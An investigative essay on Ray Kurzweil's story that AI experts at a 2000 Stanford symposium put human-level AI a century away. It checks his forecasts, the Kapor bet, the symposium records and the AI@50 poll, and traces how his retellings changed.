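# Kurzweil's story that AI experts around 1999 put human-level AI a century away

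## What Kurzweil predicted in 1999 and what he says the experts answered

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Kurzweil has worked in the field since the early 1960s, built early machines for reading print aloud and for recognising speech, and holds a research post at Google. He dates the prediction to 1999, the year of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and often tells a story about how AI experts responded to it.

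Kurzweil told this story in Barcelona in March 2025, in a talk that the website LifeArchitect transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). He said Stanford organised a conference in 2000 because of his forecast, and several hundred AI experts came. By his account, about 80% of them agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years, and he was the only one who expected it by 2029.

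People repeat this story because it sets one man with a chart against many specialists, its numbers are round, and he seems to be turning out right. Admirers already trust his record. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, for example, praises his accuracy in an endorsement printed with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The story also implies that if the experts of 2000 were wrong by seventy years, their successors' caution deserves little weight. Testing that inference requires knowing what Kurzweil had predicted.

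### The dates in the books

In 1999 Kurzweil wrote about computing power, the Turing test and intelligence in general, and he was far more definite about computing power than about the other two. People now quote 2029 as the date of a single event.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that in 2019 a $1,000 device would be "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain". By 2029 the same money would buy "the computing capacity of approximately one thousand human brains". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put one brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, or about 200 per second for each of roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons.

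The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In it, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 there would be frequent reports of computers passing the test, though under loose conditions. He predicted that in 2029 machines would pass "routinely", but people would still argue about whether machine intelligence was equal to human intelligence.

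Kurzweil was vaguer about human-level intelligence than the story suggests. In the prologue he expected machines to rival and then surpass any particular human skill "over the next several decades", and he thought the line between human and machine abilities would already be getting hard to draw in the 2010s. In his scenario for 2029, computers have read everything available to read, machines claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim. A reader could fairly take this as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2029, but could also miss it. *'Human' machines*, a review and interview in The Christian Science Monitor from March 1999, mentions 2029 once, as the date by which scientists will be able to scan a person's brain in detail and re-create its processes in a computer.

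Kurzweil later equated passing the Turing test with having human-level intelligence. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that computers will pass the test by the end of the 2020s, and in a passage that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes, he describes a pass as "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He defended this view in 2017, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, by arguing that no set of language tricks could get a machine through a valid test. In an October 2024 podcast interview with Diamandis, which *Ray Kurzweil* also reproduces, he agreed that the AI of 2029 would match or beat any human at anything, as Go programs already beat every human at Go. He has kept the same date since 1999 but now predicts a more capable AI, since a machine could pass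 for an ordinary person in a text chat and still fall far short of matching every human at everything.

Kurzweil also misremembers his earlier forecast. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), had placed the milestone between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, but the book gives a much wider range. Its section *Passing the Turing Test* divides success into four levels. At level 3, a computer arguably passes the full test and experts argue over the method; Kurzweil expected the first such reports in the 2000s, followed by decades of controversy. At level 4, no reasonable person who knows the field still doubts that computers can pass the test, and he expected that "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

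So the range he remembers ends about thirty years earlier than the one he printed. In 1990 he thought the wait could be as long as eighty years, not so far from the hundred he attributes to the experts a decade later. He also acknowledged that his forecast might be no better than Turing's. Turing had expected success within fifty years, by 2000, and Kurzweil calculated that the wait would be 1.4 to 2.4 times as long.

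### Why 2029

Kurzweil's confidence came from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that the price-performance of information technology grows exponentially. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had charted how many calculations per second a dollar bought from the 1890 US census to 1980. On a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, the points formed a smooth curve, with no visible effect from the world wars or the Great Depression. The growth continued as the hardware changed from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He projected the curve to 2050.

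In the 1999 prologue, Kurzweil estimated that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the brain, and that computers were doubling in speed every twelve months. A millionfold increase takes almost exactly twenty doublings, which gives his hardware date: computers would reach the scale of the brain around 2019 or 2020. He allowed that the million might be off by one or two powers of ten, but even a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years.

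The long-run average supports the rate less well. In Barcelona, Kurzweil said price-performance had improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every eighteen months, and at that average pace twenty doublings take thirty years. Kurzweil would answer that the doubling time has been shrinking. In the prologue, he says it fell from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to one.

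Kurzweil's forecast also assumes that the curve will continue. Its most familiar stretch is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected silicon to reach its limits around 2020, but he was sure that some other technology would take over. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the only guarantee of this was a law Kurzweil had invented. The complaint is fair, because a long run of points on a chart is good evidence for the next few points but weaker evidence that the trend is a basic attribute of the universe.

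Kurzweil's standard explanation for why other people's dates are so much later is that they assume progress will continue at a constant rate. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that our ancestors had to guess where a walking animal would be a minute later, and assuming a constant speed worked well enough that the habit stuck. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA. He says the project had collected 1% of the genome after seven years, and critics concluded that the whole would take 700 years. Kurzweil reasoned that if the total doubled every year, seven doublings would take it from 1% to past 100%. By his account, the project finished seven years later.

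The arithmetic in the genome example is right, and people do underestimate doubling. But the example works because a genome has a known length, so researchers could measure when they had sequenced 1% of it. Nobody in 1999 could say what percentage of human-level intelligence AI had reached, or whether progress on the rest would come by doubling.

The explanation also doesn't fit every critic. A researcher could accept Kurzweil's entire hardware forecast and still expect human-level AI to take a century, because a very fast computer is not enough until somebody knows what software to run on it. This was the main objection at the time, and Kurzweil knew it well. In the prologue he concedes that brain-scale capacity "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence". In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that far fewer people questioned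 the hardware than when the book came out, and that the remaining issue was software. If he was right, much of the disagreement had little to do with linear extrapolation.

His answer in those years was to copy the brain. Scientists would scan it, work out how its circuits process information, and run the same processes on a computer. He expected this work to progress exponentially too. AI Impacts reports that in his 2005 book he claimed the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. In 2017 he made the broader claim that software improves exponentially just as hardware does, though he called this "a long discussion" and moved on. In Barcelona he multiplied the hardware and software gains together and spoke of gains of "millions of quadrillion-fold". The hardware gains are based on a chart going back to 1939, but he gave the audience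 no figures for the software gains.

Brain scans contributed little to today's language models, which come from training neural networks, only loosely modelled on the brain, on enormous quantities of text. Kurzweil deserves some credit for describing this route too. In the 1999 prologue he wrote of training massively parallel neural nets to understand language, and then having computers read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the 2010s. He could not work out from any curve how much longer the software would take once the hardware existed, so the gap between his dates of 2020 for computing power and 2029 for the rest was a judgement.

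### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet on the forecast with Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Theirs was the first wager on Long Bets, a scheme run under the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002), which introduced the first bets, explained that the scheme makes the terms public, partly to learn what kinds of people forecast well, and gives the money to charity. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

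Kapor argued that a computer would have to impersonate a human through text alone, on any subject a judge raised, without the body, emotions and lived experience that people draw on when they talk. Kurzweil's case relied on reverse-engineering the brain and the accelerating pace of research.

The two men agreed on demanding rules, which Kurzweil's website published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In each trial, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. All the candidates may invent a life story. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many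 the computer must win. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in between, settles the details.

Kurzweil's version of the Turing test is much harder than a few minutes of small talk. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman made news in 2014 for supposedly passing a Turing test, Kurzweil did not claim to have won his bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his own exchange with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Such a period was level 3 of his 1990 scheme, though it came a few years later than he had predicted.

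The bet is still open in December 2026 and runs to the end of 2029. There is no known report of a session under the agreed rules or of a concession by Kapor. To settle the bet, someone has to call a session and, for any session before the final one in 2029, fund it, so good conversation from a chatbot is not enough. On the prediction site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have answered the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and their combined estimate has stood at 85% that a machine will pass in time.

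## The Stanford symposium of April 2000 and the missing poll

The conference in Kurzweil's story is almost certainly "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a public symposium that took place at Stanford on Saturday 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. The place and year match what Kurzweil said in Barcelona, and the reason for holding it partly matches.

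A mailing-list message from a Quebec reader who signed as Henry preserves the full announcement. According to the announcement, two books from 1999 prompted the symposium: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *Robot*, by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. Each man had argued independently that computers would outstrip people within the coming century. Hofstadter later wrote that serious readers would have had little reason to notice such wild-sounding books without the authors' respectable credentials and the often favourable reviews in serious places. Kurzweil's forecast therefore helped to bring about the symposium, as did Moravec's, but the announcement does not mention 2029 or any other date for human-level AI.

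Stanford's role was mainly to sponsor the symposium. The sponsors included its Symbolic Systems Program, its Center for the Study of Language and Information, its departments of computer science and philosophy, a centre for computing in the humanities, and the business school's futurist club.

The four main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection. They were joined for the panel by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who invented genetic programming, a way of evolving computer programs. Perhaps half of the eight were AI researchers in the ordinary sense. Kurzweil has since said that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was at the conference,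 but Hinton is not on the programme.

The symposium was free and open to the public. An audience member put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800 in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, which The Integrity Papers published four days later. That fits Kurzweil's "several hundred", but the crowd was made up of members of the public and any AI researchers who chose to attend that Saturday afternoon.

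### What the speakers said about timing

Moravec's talk is the best evidence against Kurzweil's memory that he stood alone. Moravec described household robots improving through four generations. The first, perhaps as early as 2010, would have about the mental capacity of a lizard and would only run application programs. The second, maybe ten years later, would be comparable to a mouse and learn from reward and punishment. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, including the feelings of the people in it, and the fourth would add abstract reasoning. He expected all this to take "thirty years, thirty, forty years even", and said this was about the time scale "the speakers have all been talking about".

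Only Kurzweil and Joy had spoken before him, so "all" covers very few people. It is also unclear whether Moravec was counting from 2000 or from the arrival of the first generation, so his end point could be anywhere from 2030 to 2050. Kurzweil may still have been the only speaker to name 2029, but Moravec, whose book had also prompted the event, was within a year of that date on one reading and about twenty years later on the other. Moravec told the audience that Kurzweil had already said nearly everything he would have said himself. They disagreed about the route. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, while Moravec wanted to start with a robot vacuum cleaner and develop it from there.

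Joy didn't dispute the schedule much either. He had just published a long warning in *Wired* about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. One listener remembered him putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%, which suggests he didn't think the dangerous machines and microbes were a hundred years off. Joy had also presented his view as a minority one, and Moravec teased him for it.

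Holland and Koza did expect slower progress. Holland thought scientists understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, which had not succeeded after five decades and billions of dollars. This was again the software objection, and Holland had spent his career writing software that adapts. When he asked Kurzweil why anything like Moore's law should apply to programs, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

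Koza argued from his own experiments, in which he had repeatedly tried to make a genetic program learn some tiny aspect of human perception or intelligence, roughly what a brain does in one second. He had found that this took about 10^15 operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Kurzweil reasonably replied that a program has to learn a skill only once and can then simply be copied. Neither Holland nor Koza is on record that day as predicting a century, or any other number of years.

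Kelly gave the firmest "no" of the afternoon, but he was addressing whether machines would replace humanity. In his remarks, published on The Technium as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species usually fill new niches and seldom push out old ones. He expected machine minds to be more like "artificial aliens" than artificial humans. He pointed out that a calculator already beat everyone in the room at arithmetic and nobody felt threatened. Someone could accept all of that and still expect human-level AI by 2029.

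Hofstadter had also chosen speakers who were unlikely to reject the whole idea, so the panel was probably as sympathetic to Kurzweil as any in 2000 could have been. The Integrity Papers reported that he told the audience he had stacked the deck, because he didn't want to spend the day on whether a machine could be conscious. He invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, which ruled out John Searle and anyone who agreed with him.

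### Looking for the vote

Kurzweil's 80% figure requires a vote, or at least a count, but the known accounts of the symposium contain no record of either.

Two members of the audience wrote long reports that April. The one in The Integrity Papers goes through the speakers one by one and describes the jokes and quarrels, but mentions no vote. The other covers the main disagreements and most of the speakers' arguments, and describes a show of hands when Merkle asked who had heard of the "broadcast architecture", a proposal to control microscopic robots by sending them instructions from outside. Hardly anyone raised a hand. Someone who remembered that would probably also have remembered hundreds of people voting on when machines would match humans.

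A poll would probably have been reported, but this isn't certain. The same writer admitted that much of the discussion was a blur. The report in The Integrity Papers is also unreliable on technical detail. It says Moravec claimed that computers ran at 10 million instructions per second and needed 1,000 million to match living things. Moravec actually said that they had already reached 1,000 million, which was about equal to a guppy. A reporter who made that mistake could also have overlooked a vote.

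Other records of the day add little. *Wired*'s news service covered the event, and Broderick (2000), an Australian novelist who had written his own book on the coming acceleration of technology, copied a passage to a mailing list in which Joy jokes about operating systems growing in size while doing nothing new. Kelly's text mentions no vote. Hofstadter returned to the subject in a later essay, but it opens with the books and their surprisingly respectful reviews rather than a tally of expert opinion.

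Recordings of the symposium would settle whether a poll was taken. Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, told an academic mailing list that Dr. Dobb's TechNetCast, the webcast of a programming magazine, was putting the talks online that June, with the panel discussion to follow. The Stanford Channel was selling videotapes. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* recommended the webcast as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. But the webcast has not turned up, and the only transcript in circulation is of Moravec's talk, which came earlier in the afternoon. The announcement reserved the final third of the programme, about an hour and a half, for audience participation. Anyone asking for a show of hands would have done so then, so the lack of a poll in the Moravec transcript is very weak evidence that none was taken.

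If a recording surfaced of Hofstadter asking the room when human-level AI would arrive, with most hands going up for a hundred years, Kurzweil's story would be based on a real memory but still not on a poll of AI experts. Nobody had checked who in the audience worked in AI. Christine Peterson, the head of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had passed the invitation to its friends and advised them to come early, and one enthusiast drove 250 miles each way. In a crowd of 700 to 800, 80% would be 560 to 640 raised hands, too many to count by eye. People in a lecture hall can also see how their neighbours vote, which could influence their own votes.

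The voters also would not have agreed on what the question meant. One listener complained that the speakers never discussed what they meant by human-level intelligence. The vote would also have been surprising for that crowd, which, according to The Integrity Papers, mostly sided with Merkle when he and Joy clashed over whether to hold technology back.

The hundred years may have come from the symposium's title, which asked in 2000 what would happen by 2100. A question like that gets people talking about a century, whatever dates they expect themselves. Hofstadter opened with a rhyming version, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", by which he meant 2093, 2493, or any other year ending in 93. Later someone asked Kurzweil and Moravec to suppose that people a hundred years from now knew how to create machine intelligence, and asked whether it could then run on the computers of 2000. This is a guess,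 but Kurzweil could easily have come away with the impression that everyone else was thinking in centuries, even if nobody took a vote.

### Other meetings that might fit

Kurzweil spoke at many events in those years, so he may have had another one in mind. The Integrity Papers describes the April symposium as the second in an impromptu series but does not identify the first. Hofstadter had held earlier public meetings at Stanford. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* announced four for October and November 1997, on whether computers were approaching human creativity. They covered chess and Go, language and literature, musical composition, and puns and humour, the last with the comedian Steve Martin. These meetings cannot have been a response to a book published in 1999.

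Kurzweil also debated the book with cultural critics. In *Partisan Review*'s *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein called Kurzweil's theory of technological change more startling than his predictions about spiritual machines, and said he was not convinced that machines would follow the path Kurzweil predicted. Rothstein was a critic rather than an AI expert, and he gave no date for human-level AI.

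A conference at Carnegie Mellon on 19 October 2000 is a better candidate, because many of its speakers had built the field. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reported on it. The university was opening a computer centre named after the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and it invited speakers to discuss whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world in 2050. Kurzweil repeated his forecast that machines would be as intelligent as a human by 2030.

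Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, began his talk by saying that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. This is the closest thing on record to the rebuff in Kurzweil's story, but Reddy's reason was that he did not think society would spend billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities. The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter gave no date, but said a machine would have to reproduce the whole range of human cognition, including emotion and dreams, before it could think.

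Reddy and Gelernter were in the minority. Scientific American described the panel as "mostly true believers" and said they expected machines to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. The panel mainly argued about whether the machines would obey us or destroy us. The 50-year figure may partly reflect the organisers' choice of 2050 as the conference's subject, just as a 100-year figure would suit a symposium about 2100. If Kurzweil was thinking of the Carnegie Mellon conference, he got both the location and the experts' estimate wrong, giving 100 years instead of 50. There is no sign of a vote there either.

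Kurzweil and Hofstadter shared a Stanford stage again in May 2006, at the Singularity Summit, a day of talks about machines that would surpass human intelligence. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by an attendee, says Hofstadter's best point was that the whole subject needed more rigorous discussion. The summit is easy to confuse with the 2000 symposium, since both took place at Stanford, featured both men and covered much the same topic. The post also records no poll, and the summit came seven years after Kurzweil's 1999 book.

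### What AI researchers said about dates

The experts of 2000 may have believed what Kurzweil says they believed even if no one took a vote, but there seems to be no survey to confirm it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, knew of no expert survey on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. A poll of several hundred AI experts in 2000 would fall within that gap and would be several times larger than the previous known survey. His careful search for old forecasts didn't find one, which is better evidence against a formal poll than the fact that two people in the audience didn't mention it.

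The 1972 survey does show that many researchers expected a long wait even in a more hopeful time. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Of those who estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By 2000, the first group had turned out to be wrong. The last option had no upper limit, so we can't tell how many of the 42% were thinking of a century.

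Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier promises had embarrassed the field. For example, when Simon spoke at a Carnegie Mellon conference in 2000, Scientific American reminded its readers that he had once predicted machines capable of any human work by 1985. He had made that prediction by 1960, and Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate it, since Simon also expected humans to keep an advantage in many jobs. At the conference, Simon told the audience that the task was to make the future, not to predict it.

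The best-known statements about dates from senior researchers were nearly jokes about how nobody knew. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, said in 1977 that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Marvin Minsky, another founder, quoted a version of the line in 1981 with four to 400 years. In an interview published in 1997, two years before Kurzweil's book, Minsky cited it again as the realistic view he had held around 1970. Both ranges include a hundred years, but they also include thirty. If a single middle figure is needed, the geometric mean is 40 years for Minsky's version and 50 for McCarthy's.

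The people who did publish dates in the 1990s were an unusual group. In a collection of 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser traced 18 to a close circle of futurists who talked on a few mailing lists, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample. The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate computing power, as Kurzweil's does.

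So most of the people who published a predicted year for human-level AI already found the question exciting, and a researcher who thought it was a century away had little reason to write about it. Kurzweil may well have often heard "a hundred years" in conversation from people who never put it in print, since it would have been an unremarkable thing for an AI researcher to say in 2000. The published statements of the time cannot show how many researchers would have said it, or whether the share was anywhere near 80%.

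## How the story changed from 2006 to 2026

Kurzweil did once defend his date at a conference that polled its participants on human-level AI, but that conference was AI@50, held at Dartmouth College in July 2006. It marked fifty years since the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Kurzweil's talk was titled "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century".

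### The poll at AI@50

According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, participants answered seven questions in what seems to have been an informal poll. One question asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% chose "More than 50 years" and 41% chose "Never". The other 18% chose something sooner, a range that included Kurzweil's date, then 23 years away.

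It is unclear who the respondents were. AI Impacts does not know how many people attended or voted, and the web page that reported the results has gone offline. Muehlhauser suspected that many of the respondents were college students. The programme from Dartmouth College (2006) suggests a mixed audience. It lists 32 speakers, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Google's Peter Norvig, and says a defence research grant paid for 25 young postdocs to attend. The organisers made extensive use of an electronic voting system for the audience, so a poll would have been easy to run and anyone with a handset could have taken part.

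Muehlhauser's other doubt was that people may have read the question as partly about consciousness. The wording encourages that reading. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, reprinted in the programme, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Someone who thought a machine could match people at every intellectual task but would never have an inner life could reasonably have answered "Never". The 41% may therefore overstate how many thought human-level AI was impossible.

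Kurzweil has summed up the result as a consensus of 50 years, which is more optimistic than the recorded answers. The median answer was "More than 50 years". This holds even without the people who said never, since those who chose "More than 50 years" make up 41 of the remaining 59 percentage points. He seems to have taken the lower limit of that answer as the estimate and overlooked the other popular answer, never.

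The AI@50 poll is the only one in Kurzweil's story that we can check against a record, so it is a useful test of how he reports polls. He was right that the poll took place and roughly right about the question. He got the result wrong in a way that helped his argument that experts had moved towards his view since the Stanford conference.

### Ten versions of the Stanford story

The oldest version found so far dates from November 2016, more than sixteen years after the symposium. It appears in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, the transcript of a panel that met just after that month's US presidential election, judging by the speakers' remarks. Kurzweil told the audience that Stanford had held a conference on his "startling claim" and that "we took a poll". He said the consensus was that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, if it ever came, and that a quarter of the experts thought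 it never would. He published books on the subject in 2005 and 2012, and a printed version from those years would be better evidence than his later remarks on stage.

Kurzweil has told the story many times since. He repeated it at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017 and to Lex Fridman in 2022, in the podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*. LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil* has transcripts of four more tellings, from March 2023 to March 2025. He also told it on the radio programme Science Friday, in an interview about his 2024 book, and to the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, in *AI escape velocity*. Peter Diamandis gave his own account in December 2023.

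| Date | Source | Organiser | Attendance | Said never | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Worth | Stanford | Not given | 25% | Hundreds of years |
| 2017 | Council on Foreign Relations | Stanford AI department | Not given | 25% | Hundreds of years |
| 2022 | Fridman's *Ray Kurzweil* | Stanford | AI experts, no number | 20% | Average of 100 years |
| March 2023 | LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* | Stanford | Not given | Unclear | 100 years |
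| Summer 2023 | LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* | Stanford | AI experts from around the world, no number | Not given | 100 years |
| December 2023 | Diamandis | Stanford | About 150 | 20% | Most said at least 100 years |
| About 2024 | Science Friday | Stanford | About 1,000 | Nobody | More than 30 years |
| October 2024 | LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* | Stanford | Several hundred, including Geoffrey Hinton | Not given | 100 years |
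| March 2025 | LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* | Stanford | Several hundred AI experts | Not given | 100 years |
| Undated | Bessemer Venture Partners | Stanford | AI experts from all over the world, no number | Not given | 100 years |

In every version of the story, Kurzweil says that Stanford held a conference because of his 1999 forecast, and that the experts there expected human-level AI much later than he did. The symposium was at Stanford, but it was prompted by Moravec's book as well as Kurzweil's forecast. Almost every other detail varies, including the year of the conference, which he gave as 1999 when he spoke to Fridman and as 2000 in Barcelona.

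The attendance figures range from about 150 to about 1,000. In October 2024 Kurzweil said on Diamandis's podcast that several hundred people had come. Diamandis, who had put the number at about 150 ten months earlier, did not object. Kurzweil's numbers are better, because an audience member in 2000 estimated the crowd at 700 to 800. He describes the crowd much less accurately. He told Fridman the event was an international conference of AI experts, and in other versions he said they came from around the world, but it was a free symposium open to the public.

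Kurzweil also named a more specialised organiser at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said the Stanford AI department had found his prediction "daunting" and called the conference in response. The closest match among the actual sponsors was the computer science department. By the summer of 2023, he was saying that the whole university had been "so alarmed" that it held an international conference.

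Kurzweil's best-known figure, the 80%, seems to have started as the share of experts left after subtracting those who answered never. In 2016 and 2017 he said 25% had answered never, and did not mention 80%. When he spoke to Fridman, he lowered the 25% to 20%, with the other 80% thinking human-level AI would arrive at some point. In March 2023 he garbled the figure, telling an audience that 80% "didn't think we would do it, but they thought it would take 100 years". That summer he returned to the earlier meaning, saying 80% agreed with him that a computer would pass the Turing test but thought it would take a hundred years. In October 2024 he said that "80% thought it would be 100 years", which makes it the share of experts who gave one particular date.

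These versions describe different polls. If 80% only think human-level AI is possible, their dates could be spread over several centuries, whereas 80% naming a hundred years would be an astonishing level of agreement for any group of researchers. Kurzweil also told Fridman that the average answer was 100 years, but nobody can average a set of dates when a fifth of them are "never". He could have meant the median forecast. He also called it the first time AI experts worldwide had been polled on the question, although the 1972 survey had asked a similar one.

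The question Kurzweil says the experts were asked has also changed. In 2016 he said it was when computers would achieve "the full range of human intelligence", and in 2023 it was when they would pass the Turing test. In Barcelona he said the experts had agreed that "we would reach AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term few people used in 2000. Kurzweil treats all of these as the same milestone, so he may not notice that the question changes. But a single poll would have used one wording, and nobody seems to have quoted it.

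Not all the changes to Kurzweil's story make him look better. In his 2016 version, the experts expected to wait hundreds of years, and a quarter of them thought human-level AI would never happen. They were further from his view than the experts in his 2025 version. On Science Friday he said everybody agreed that it would happen. If he had wanted to exaggerate his isolation, he would have kept the earlier numbers. The story is now simpler, with one round percentage and one round date.

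### Whether Geoffrey Hinton was there

In October 2024, Kurzweil told Diamandis that Geoffrey Hinton was at the Stanford conference, was among those who expected a wait of a hundred years, and now admits he was wrong. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, and the claim that he attended is the most specific detail in any version of the story.

Hinton is not on the symposium's list of speakers. He could have been in the audience, but in April 2000 he was running a research unit at University College London, and neither of the two long reports by audience members mentions him. Kurzweil had also discussed Hinton earlier without linking him to the symposium. In 2016 he praised Hinton, then a colleague at Google, for helping to make deep neural networks work, and a few minutes later told the Stanford story without him. In April 2022 a questioner said Hinton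 thought AI needed another breakthrough, and Kurzweil replied only that Hinton had "always been more conservative than I have".

Hinton and Kurzweil did speak at the same conference in July 2006. Dartmouth College's programme for AI@50 lists talks by both, with Hinton's on network models. Many AI experts attended, and in a poll there, 82% said human-level AI would take more than 50 years or never come. AI@50 fits Kurzweil's story about Stanford better than the Stanford symposium does, and he may have gradually merged the two events.

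The timing of the changes gives some support to the idea that Kurzweil merged the two stories. In 2016 and 2017 he still told them separately, one after the other, and gave each its own numbers. In the four later tellings that LifeArchitect transcribed, he no longer mentions AI@50, and in one of them he places Hinton at Stanford. But a merger doesn't explain all the numbers. The surviving results of the Dartmouth poll show no option for a hundred years, and 41% said never, far more than the 20 or 25% in Kurzweil's accounts. His 80% may simply be what remains after subtracting 20%.

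Another meeting that week could have added to the confusion. On Saturday 15 July, Kurzweil gave a talk with almost the same title as his Dartmouth one to the Fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, researchers the association had honoured for their work. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he began with what machines still could not do. He said children were ahead of them and cited Minsky's point that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie shoelaces. He had therefore defended his date that week to two audiences he could fairly have called AI experts.

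Kurzweil may also simply have chosen Hinton as a convenient example. Shortly before Kurzweil mentioned him, Diamandis had been reminiscing about a summit where Kurzweil, Hinton and Elon Musk had all taken part, and Hinton is the most famous AI researcher to have publicly shortened his forecast.

Hinton did change his mind, but his account of his earlier view differs from Kurzweil's. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. "Even longer" could include a hundred years, but someone who had voted for a century would be unlikely to describe his old view that way.

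### The story in print and at second hand

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes the reception of his 1999 forecast without mentioning the Stanford conference in the main text. He writes that many observers at the time thought the milestone "would never be reached". To show that experts long considered his date extremely optimistic, he cites a 2018 survey whose combined forecast was around 2060.

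If Kurzweil had a reference for a poll of several hundred AI experts in 2000, this passage was the obvious place to cite it. The book has almost ninety pages of notes, and he thanks a researcher for the "meticulous research" behind it. A poll taken just after his forecast would also have been much better evidence of how the field received it than a survey from 2018. He may have had other reasons for leaving the poll out, so the omission does not prove that he or his researcher looked for it and failed to find it. But around the time the book was published, he told Diamandis and Science Friday a far more detailed story than the one in this passage.

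Other people have repeated the story less carefully. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), a session description for a September 2024 event, states as fact that experts 25 years earlier believed human-level intelligence would take computers 100 years. It doesn't name Kurzweil or a conference as the source, so a reader would assume that somebody had surveyed the field. The podcast network TWiT at least kept the conference in its AI-written, human-edited summary of an interview with Kurzweil. The summary cites "a Stanford conference of experts in 2000" as evidence of the scepticism he faced, and the same sentence includes his claim that 86% of his predictions have been accurate.

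These retellings add no evidence, because they all seem to go back to Kurzweil. They also make the story harder to check, because someone who looks it up in 2026 will find it on the sites of respectable organisations and could easily mistake the retellings for independent confirmation.

### A real memory with unreliable numbers

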